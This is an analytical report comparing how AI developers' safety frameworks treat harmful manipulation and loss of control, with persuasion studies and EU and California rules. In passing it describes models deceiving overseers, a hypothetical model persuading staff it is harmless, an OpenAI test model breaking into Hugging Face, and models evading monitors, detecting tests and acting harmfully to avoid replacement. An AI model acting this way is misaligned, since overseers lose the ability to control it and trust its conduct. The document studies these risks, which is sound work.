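According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These investigations include finding and disrupting influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert attempts to shape public opinion.

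In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support the ban. It promises to keep studying its models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. It also cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

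Some of these measures deal with problems that a capability test would miss. A model with ordinary persuasive ability can still be useful to someone running thousands of fake accounts, and only an investigation will find that person. But none of the measures sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Until OpenAI detects a violation, a ban on political manipulation does little to stop a user who ignores it. Records of where content came from can expose a fake video, but they don't make a plausible argument less convincing.

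### The dispute over the removal

The people Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed about the change. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, described it fairly neutrally as a move from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators or OpenAI's usage rules. He noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other research institutions, called the framework an example of the technology sector's hubris. She argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI, and those living in authoritarian states. OpenAI studies emotional well-being outside the framework, which it reserves for harm on a much larger scale. This addresses her concern about individual vulnerable users, but is a weaker response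 to her concern about authoritarian states, where manipulation could affect an entire population.

Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools to counter AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. OpenAI's published explanation does not address its motives, and outsiders cannot determine them from the documents.

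Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their models were getting closer to it. GPT-4o's rating gives her concern some support, because under the 2023 rules OpenAI could not have released a model rated one level higher. But OpenAI changed those rules in the same revision that removed persuasion. Under version 2, it can release a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards, so it did not need to remove persuasion to release a highly persuasive model. The removal had a smaller benefit for OpenAI, which no longer had to test for persuasion, publish the results and show that its safeguards were adequate.

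An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Fortune, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, and considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release. He also called persuasion a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The last point is a good one, because the same ability to persuade could do good or harm. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

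*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, also calls the removal of persuasion right, although it severely criticises OpenAI's safeguards. It expresses some concern about models that manipulate or deceive, but much less about the effect on people's views that OpenAI had concentrated on. The distinction matters because a model that deceives its overseers is dangerous even if it does not influence how anyone votes.

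Mowshowitz makes the most detailed case against the removal, and his main concern is future models. He agrees that other parts of OpenAI, and society at large, should deal with Medium-level persuasion. He does not think society could respond to a model at the Critical level, even if people knew it was coming and tried to prepare. Such a model could convince the people who talk to it of nearly anything, including that it was not especially persuasive, and might be able to convince other AI systems too. If a company waits for clear signs of harm, the model may by then have convinced its staff that there is none.

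OpenAI has not answered this argument directly. It could reply that no existing model was near Critical in 2025 and that it could restore the category later. Mowshowitz would answer that a preparedness policy exists to track risks long before they become problems. He seems right, at least about testing, because a company can run a persuasion test every few months at modest cost without yet knowing what it would do about a bad result. His scenario of near-universal persuasion is much more speculative, and readers who find it far-fetched will see the removal as a smaller loss.

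### The return in May 2026

In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament objected to the latest draft of the EU Code because it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final Code made assessing harmful manipulation mandatory, so by signing it OpenAI committed to assess a risk much like the one it had stopped testing for a few months earlier.

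OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the European duties began for new models and almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then, the Preparedness Framework was the main public account of how OpenAI managed severe risks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following that framework's safeguards for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group therefore treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that bound OpenAI in California.

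The removal left OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework without coverage of manipulation, a risk that the EU's rules list but SB 53 does not. The framework mentioned persuasion only to explain why it was left out, though OpenAI may have given the EU's AI Office a fuller document during those months.

The new framework has an entry for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including the use of a model for influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns against public opinion or democratic processes. The Code's definition is wider in some respects. It mentions beliefs as well as behaviour, and covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI's examples are all campaigns that people run with a model's help. A model that manipulated one minister, or its own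 developer's executives, could fall under OpenAI's general definition but would not resemble any of the examples.

The entry is also much thinner than those for the other three risks.

| Risk in OpenAI's compliance framework | Tiers | Highest tier | Severity and probability estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Yes |
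| CBRN | Three, with the upper two limited to biological and chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and acts so stealthily that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control | Yes |
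| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No |

The top two tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so OpenAI mainly had to add a lower tier for each domain. It had no current manipulation thresholds to copy because it had deleted its earlier ones in 2025.

OpenAI explains the missing tiers by calling its approach "exploratory" and the field new. It also argues that measures such as monitoring after release can address many of these risks better than evaluating models beforehand. But the newness of a field evidently does not stop OpenAI from drafting provisional tiers, since it wrote three for loss of control and describes most of them as exploratory too.

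OpenAI's argument for monitoring is stronger, at least for influence operations. A test before release can show how convincing a model's writing is, but not who will set up fake accounts, whom they will target or whether anyone will believe them. OpenAI can observe some of this once people are using the model, and can then close the accounts involved.

However, monitoring does not help OpenAI decide whether to release a model, and it depends on an earlier judgement about what to watch. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident concerned hacking inside a test environment, so it is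 not direct evidence about political manipulation. But a company that has not measured how persuasive a model is could also underestimate it when deciding how closely to watch its users.

### Whether the entry satisfies the EU Code

OpenAI's public entry lacks the measurable tiers that the Code requires. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but the Code allows no such exception for a specified risk.

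This weakens other parts of the process. The Code requires estimates of severity and probability, but OpenAI says it currently makes them only for the other three risks. When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin. It is unclear what OpenAI reviews for manipulation, or what it adds the margin to.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because the public document only summarises the framework it must give to the AI Office, and the full version may contain more. Under the heading for manipulation, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" is subject to further research and may change substantially, although no tier appears there. The phrase is a small hint that the full version contains one, but it may equally be left over from an earlier draft or refer loosely to the whole category. If a full set of tiers does exist, it is odd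 that OpenAI published the tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, since a description of persuasive ability would hardly help an attacker.

OpenAI could also argue that a bad tier is worse than none. Under its 2023 levels, nobody could have said with confidence when a model had become a "country-wide change agent". A company that adopts an arbitrary threshold may satisfy a regulator without making anyone safer, and might watch less closely for misuse below the threshold. This is a fair criticism of the Code, but signatories accepted the rule when they signed. The criticism also applies only to the upper levels. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with professional writers in 2024 and could use a similar comparison to define at least one measurable tier above its current models.

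On the published text alone, the entry does not meet the Code's rules on tiers. Only the unpublished framework could change that conclusion, and the AI Office can check it. OpenAI promises to write a remediation plan and update the framework if it finds that it is not adhering to the Code. It also promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months from the dates SB 53 and the Code took effect, so the first assessment for California is due by 1 January 2027.

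### Changes since May 2026, and what system cards report

The manipulation entry does not appear to have changed since publication. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies online, recorded an update to the framework's web page on 9 September 2026, but only the formatting and the links to related content changed. The service compared versions of the web page, so it could have missed a change to the PDF that contains the framework. OpenAI has committed to publishing a change log within 30 days of any material update.

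The Preparedness Framework is more likely to change soon. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and extend beyond it. It considered this urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during both training and deployment, and OpenAI does not mention persuasion. The new monitoring system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, all of which concern a model's effects on computer systems rather than on people's beliefs.

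OpenAI said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI appears not to have replaced that version by early December, so persuasion remains outside the framework.

This also affects what OpenAI tells the public about each new model. The Preparedness Framework commits it to publishing capability results only for Tracked Categories. The system cards for o3, released the day after the 2025 revision, and GPT-5, released that August, report on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Neither gives a persuasion rating like GPT-4o's. Under its compliance framework, OpenAI also publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports, but it does not yet estimate the severity or probability of manipulation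 risks. OpenAI could include a persuasion test in a later card, but neither framework commits it to running one. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's overview of its safeguards from 18 November 2026, has sections on containing models during research, testing their alignment, and protecting against misuse after release, but none on manipulation.

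## How other developers treat harmful manipulation, and whether it can be measured

OpenAI says its manipulation entry lacks tiers partly because the field is new. Google DeepMind also considers the research immature, but it had set a threshold eight months earlier. Anthropic covers manipulation in one of its two policies, Microsoft added it in February 2026, and Meta has left it out of two frameworks in a row. Researchers have run several large experiments on AI persuasion, and the results can be used to check whether manipulation is too poorly understood to set a threshold.

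### Google DeepMind's threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse its conversations with people to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind kept this definition in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026. A footnote in that version explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

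Google DeepMind's definition concerns people who interact with the model, so it might not cover a model that wrote ten thousand social media posts for a propaganda office. OpenAI's examples, by contrast, are all campaigns of roughly that kind. Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, by which it means harm from threat actors who use a released or stolen model. That would not obviously cover a company that secretly biased its own chatbot, or a model that manipulated people on its own initiative.

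Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory", explaining that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that both the threshold and its assessment of the risk may change substantially. It does not list the high-stakes contexts or say how large a change in belief is "substantial".

The framework's rules still apply despite the label. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may release the model to outsiders only after an internal governance body accepts that argument. The same process applies to CBRN weapons and cyberattack. The process is somewhat flexible, since Google DeepMind may consider whether a competitor's model is equally capable and less well protected. The rule on safeguards covers only external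 release, not use inside the company.

For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends securing a model's weights at a level that should stop insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so more expensive security would not justify slowing innovation. OpenAI and Meta use the speed of a harm to decide whether to include it in their frameworks, while Google DeepMind uses it only to decide how much security to recommend, which seems the better use of it. The argument does little to weaken protection against manipulation anyway, because Google DeepMind recommends the same level for CBRN weapons and cyberattack.

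Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation or cyberattack. A model could therefore become persuasive enough to do considerable damage without reaching any level at which the framework requires safeguards against manipulation. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, and investigates when a model reaches one. If it finds the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. It may also add tracked levels for other risks later.

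In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that Google DeepMind has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk. She refers readers to a separate safety report on the model and does not say in the post how close Gemini came to the threshold.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In announcing the framework, Anthropic listed the risks it covers as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Seven months later, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on the company's voluntary commitments, listed the same risks plus harmful manipulation.

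Anthropic may have revised the framework in between. Alternatively, the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and the announcement may have left it out because it was about Californian law, which does not list that risk. The Hub describes the framework as a document of December 2025 and mentions no revision, which slightly supports the second explanation. However, Anthropic updated the page on 23 July 2026, ten days before the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules, and that timing suggests a revision. Neither page gives a date for any change.

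On both pages, Anthropic mentions a tiered system for evaluating models against the listed risks but does not describe the tiers. The system may not cover manipulation, since OpenAI's compliance framework also relies on tiers but has none for that risk. If Anthropic's does cover it, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had no manipulation threshold in August 2025, when Anthropic studied election integrity separately, and version 3 did not add one. Anthropic presents this policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law, but on manipulation its compliance framework covers more than the voluntary policy. The EU Code is the most likely reason. When Anthropic introduced version 3, it wrote that it addresses the European, Californian and New York requirements through public documents that include the compliance framework.

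The gap in the voluntary policy matters more for Anthropic than for most companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

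### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Leaving manipulation out is not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, although several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, does not list manipulation as either a covered risk or an emerging one. It covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The emerging risks are those Meta believes could be catastrophic but cannot yet test well enough to cover: radiological and nuclear weapons, physical autonomy (such as a model directing a swarm of drones), and some further forms of loss of control.

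Meta does not specifically explain why it excludes manipulation, but it does give four general criteria for including a risk. These closely resemble OpenAI's five but lack a separate criterion for measurability. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms may not meet these criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them, and it leaves such harms to its other safety and integrity processes.

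Political manipulation fits that description well. Meta also has better opportunities than most AI developers to find influence operations, because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But because those processes lie outside the framework, Meta does not promise in it to measure how persuasive a model is, or to hold back one that is too persuasive. A lack of good tests can't explain the omission, since the list of emerging risks exists for subjects that researchers can't yet test properly, and Meta left manipulation off that list too.

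Meta does count one kind of manipulation under cybersecurity, where it includes fraud, extortion and scams on a very large scale, including schemes in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim before taking their money. Meta plans to identify which steps currently limit scammers, test whether a model removes those limits, and set thresholds for high risk accordingly. A model might therefore reach a threshold if it could scam a million people out of their savings, but not if it could persuade the same people not to vote.

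Microsoft, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework in its February 2026 revision. Of the three legal texts it credits for the revision, only the EU Code lists manipulation, so the Code is almost certainly why Microsoft added the category. Microsoft applies the same ratings to manipulation as to its other domains, and the same commitment to pause if safeguards fall short.

Amazon's February 2025 framework does not include manipulation among its risk domains. xAI organised its August 2025 framework around malicious use and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave both companies 0% for justifying the risks they left out, so neither offered a reason an outsider could assess. xAI has since published a fuller framework, which may treat manipulation differently. Unlike Meta, both companies signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so they must assess manipulation anyway.

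### What laboratory tests can measure

In its March 2026 research, Google DeepMind tried to build the kind of test that its threshold needs. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers first recorded each person's attitude to a subject, then randomly assigned each person to a baseline without AI, a model that wasn't explicitly told to manipulate, or a model that was. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and observed a choice, such as how to invest in a simulated market or which dietary supplement to prefer.

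The researchers measured whether a model changed people's minds (efficacy) separately from how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity). Models used these tactics most when told to. The models were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another.

This last result makes a capability threshold harder to apply. A developer cannot test a model on investment decisions and conclude that it is safe around elections, so it needs a separate test for every context it cares about. The finding supports Google DeepMind's decision to tie its threshold to particular contexts, though the company still has to name them. The study is less useful for a threshold based on observed harm, because King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Propensity is still a useful measure here, since a company can count manipulative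 tactics in real conversations even if it does not know whether they worked.

King's post contains no effect sizes, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports many. Researchers from institutions including Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four experiments, which involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

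Except in the group of ordinary participants, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
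| Elite debaters | 56 competitors, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

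When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

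A final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The authors cite earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so a developer whose threshold relies only on asking people what they think may miss effects on what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

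These experiments show that a company could write a measurable capability threshold today, such as outperforming elite debaters in a short text conversation. That threshold would be far clearer than OpenAI's old "country-wide change agent". But frontier models have already passed it, so a signatory of the EU Code could not use it as the tier that its models have yet to reach. Passing it is also weak evidence that a model could cause severe harm, because nobody knows whether a five-point lead over a debating champion brings a model any closer to changing the result of a national election.

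*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an earlier study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Signatories of the Code could also start from a trend like this when they estimate how soon a model will reach a higher tier, though a forecast from computing power alone would be rough.

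### Persuasion and deception

Another problem with a threshold based on persuasiveness is that much persuasion is harmless or useful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. King makes a similar distinction. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, so some of what they measured was not manipulation by these definitions. A model could reach a persuasion threshold because it explains policies clearly.

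The line is hard to draw when a persuasive model mixes true and false claims and its audience cannot tell them apart. A better test would tell the model to argue for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 3,996 Americans, each of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and in the main tests they allowed it to lie.

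Models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. On average, arguing against a theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it, although it produced more large changes in belief. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect on people who had been misled.

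A company could therefore test manipulation much as it tests help with weapons. It would measure what the model can do without safeguards, then add them and measure again. The success of corrections is one argument for a threshold that waits for observed harm, but only if someone notices the false claims and reaches the people who heard them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, researchers assign people to a conversation whose purpose is to change their minds. People who use a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet have not agreed to such a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a preregistered study of a situation closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 participants.

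One group was assigned a custom-built chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

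Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for mass politics, at least on the evidence of one policy. It is less reassuring about the "high-stakes decision-makers" in the EU Code's definition, because someone who wants to influence a minister may need only one long conversation, and a minister's decision can affect millions of people. Even a one-point shift matters if a company, or an intruder in its systems, biases a chatbot that much of the electorate uses.

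The effects of persuasion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This supports the view, implicit in Meta's criteria, that people can recover from persuasion. But a campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day, because voters can't change their votes afterwards.

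There is also little sign that AI persuasion has changed events so far. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of these models' persuasive power outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Simon also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than the studies suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues concede part of this, because their participants were volunteers who talked with a chatbot for about 15 minutes, and few voters will do that with a chatbot run by someone they don't know.

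### Is manipulation too immature for a threshold?

This no longer holds as a claim about measurement. Researchers can compare a model with named groups of humans, measure behaviour as well as opinion, test safeguards and follow people for months. They can also define a tier that models have apparently not reached. A developer could say, for example, that a model reaches its upper tier if a covert version shifts users' views by ten points in eight weeks. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for this purpose, and it shifted views by one point. Ten points would be an arbitrary threshold, but so is the eight-hour hacking task in METR's example framework, and outsiders could learn from either what the company was looking for.

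Such a test would take eight weeks, which is a long time between training a model and releasing it, and would need thousands of participants. A developer might run it once or twice a year and use shorter conversations to check the models in between. Ethics also limit what researchers can try. King says Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation in more sensitive situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs.

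The claim is much stronger for severe harm. No experiment connects a shift of a given number of points to a stolen election or a war, and a developer that relied on a single kind of test could badly misjudge the danger, given the gap between 21 points and 1. A company that barred the release of any model as persuasive as an elite debater might hold back useful models for very little benefit.

That uncertainty is a reason to rely on observed harm instead, and OpenAI leans towards this when it argues for monitoring after release. But harm of this kind is hard to observe. Velez and colleagues could detect a one-point shift only because they had a randomly assigned comparison group that used an unmodified chatbot. A company that monitors accounts for abuse has no such group. It can find fake accounts and manipulative messages, but it can't tell whether they changed anyone's mind, and it may have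 no data on people who read the output on another company's platform. It probably wouldn't have proof of a serious effect until after the election.

Observed harm therefore works better as a check on capability tests than as a replacement for them. A developer could set a provisional capability threshold, require modest safeguards at that level, and adjust the threshold up or down based on evidence from real use. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold roughly follows this approach but does not specify numbers.

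### Where the six developers stand

Google DeepMind and Microsoft reach the top level of the coverage scale because they tie release decisions to a level of risk from manipulation. The scale covers commitments, so Google DeepMind's vague wording does not lower its place, but that wording could be a problem under the EU Code's rule on measurable tiers.

| Developer | Coverage of harmful manipulation | Basis |
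|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions | One exploratory threshold; safety case required before external release |
| Microsoft | Threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions | Rating from low to critical; pause if safeguards cannot reduce it to medium |
| Anthropic | At least named in the compliance framework; absent from the voluntary policy | The compliance framework has tiers, but Anthropic's summaries do not show whether manipulation has its own |
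| Meta | Absent | Not among the main or emerging risks, although mass scams count under cybersecurity |
| Amazon | Absent from the public framework | Not among the domains declared in February 2025 |
| xAI | Uncertain | Domains declared in August 2025 were malicious use and loss of control; a fuller framework followed |

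## Loss of control, including its absence from Meta's framework until 2026

The EU Code and SB 53 differ on manipulation, but both name loss of control. Meta left it out of its framework until April 2026, and Amazon's public framework still has no entry for it. The other five developers cover it but mean different things by the term.

### Evasion, unsupervised harm and automated research

A model evades its operators if it hides its actions from their monitoring, copies itself to a computer they don't control, or resists shutdown. It causes unsupervised harm if it does something dangerous while nobody is watching closely, even if its operators could have stopped it at any moment. For instance, an AI agent that a company uses to collect unpaid bills might start extorting customers over a weekend. Automated AI research can be dangerous even if the model doing it never misbehaves, because it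 might help produce new models faster than people can test them.

The EU Code's definition of loss of control centres on evasion and similar failures. The Code treats automated research only as a possible source of that risk and has no separate item for unsupervised harm. SB 53 names evasion, lists unsupervised cyberattack and serious crime as separate items, and does not mention automated research.

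SB 53 is also poorly suited to gradual loss of control. Its definition, given in full in a California State Assembly committee analysis, counts only deaths, injuries or losses "arising from a single incident". If a hospital system came to depend on a model until no doctor could check its decisions, the harm might be spread over thousands of small errors, none of which would count on its own.

### How Meta justified its narrow scope in 2025

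Meta (2025) built its first framework by working backwards from catastrophes. It chose outcomes it had to prevent, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, described threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, and listed the abilities a model would need to carry out each scenario. If tests showed that a model lacked those abilities, Meta could conclude that the model would not bring about the outcome through that scenario.

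Meta reserved its most serious rating, critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Even then, Meta would look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again, which could lower the rating to high.

All the outcomes concerned cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. Meta called these the most urgent, and argued that its method let it concentrate on them instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. It also argued that thresholds based on outcomes are more durable than those based on abilities, because abilities change with each generation of models while the disasters people want to avoid stay much the same.

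Meta had four criteria for including a risk, but it did not discuss loss of control or explain which criterion that risk failed. The most likely one is plausibility, since Meta required a scenario that it could simulate, and in early 2025 few people had a convincing simulation of a model escaping human control.

The definitions probably mattered more than the criteria. Meta defined threat scenarios as accounts of how different *threat actors* might use a model to cause a catastrophe. A team that starts by asking what attackers could do with a model is unlikely to consider how a model might cause harm without an attacker. Meta did mention two relevant abilities, but only as complications in testing: deception could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research could make a model more capable than it had seemed.

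A short list of risks was defensible. Meta published more concrete scenarios than most of its competitors, and a company can test a few well-described dangers more thoroughly than a dozen vague ones. But while prioritising is a reason to give loss of control fewer staff or a later deadline, it doesn't explain why the risk was missing altogether, even from a list of subjects for research.

### The outcomes and thresholds in version 2

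In version 2 of its framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which humans lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world. The EU Code uses the same verbs, except for "contain".

Meta changed its definition of an outcome to fit loss of control into its method. The cyber and biological outcomes are still disasters, or steps very close to one, while the loss-of-control outcomes are failures of the means Meta uses to control its models. Meta argues that nobody can list all the harms an out-of-control model might cause, but that many routes to those harms pass through the same few failures. It assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow, reasoning that such a system would not perform as intended forever.

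Meta kept the same four criteria almost word for word in version 2, and loss of control meets them only because Meta assumes the catastrophic outcome. That seems a sensible way to handle a risk whose end point is so uncertain, but it weakens the earlier justification for leaving the risk out. Meta could have made the same assumption in 2025, and it has not made a similar one for manipulation.

Meta chose testing before deployment and monitoring during operation as its two control mechanisms. It assesses each with a fairly easy checkpoint, then with a more realistic test for models that pass.

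| Outcome | Threat scenario | Checkpoint | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta can no longer evaluate safety before deployment | AI development moves faster than Meta's testing | The model consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more | The model does research typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or AI progress speeds up substantially |
| Meta can no longer evaluate safety before deployment | Behaviour in tests fails to predict behaviour in use | The model changes its performance on selected tests when the evaluation is designed to elicit this | The model recognises tests and adapts to them consistently without detection, or Meta can't rule this out |
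| Meta can no longer monitor behaviour during operation | The model evades monitors, or disables or corrupts them | The model pursues a second, conflicting task alongside its main one with little loss of performance | The model also gets past monitoring consistently without detection, or Meta can't rule this out |

A model that passes no checkpoint receives a rating of moderate or lower, and Meta doesn't have to add safeguards for this risk. If a model passes a checkpoint and then appears, in the enhanced tests, to contribute substantially to a scenario, Meta does further analysis, including writing safety cases, to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

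The phrase "can't rule this out" is the best part of these thresholds, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities will leave little evidence of them, and a developer that waited for proof would wait too long. However, the framework doesn't put a number on "consistently", which appears in nearly every threshold.

Meta defines faster AI progress more precisely. A model would have to master at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and science, within six months of each benchmark's publication.

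The framework also sets limits on how models behave. Meta's examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI uses, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced. These limits apply only once a model has reached certain abilities, such as completing most two-hour software tasks.

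Both limits are lax. A model could act harmfully in half of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios and still be within the limit. The two figures are the only numerical limits on conduct that the framework sets for loss of control, but Meta calls them illustrative and open to revision, and considers them alongside other evidence.

### Looser labels, lower triggers

Meta also changed the consequences of a high or critical rating in all its risk domains. According to its change log, the label for critical models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

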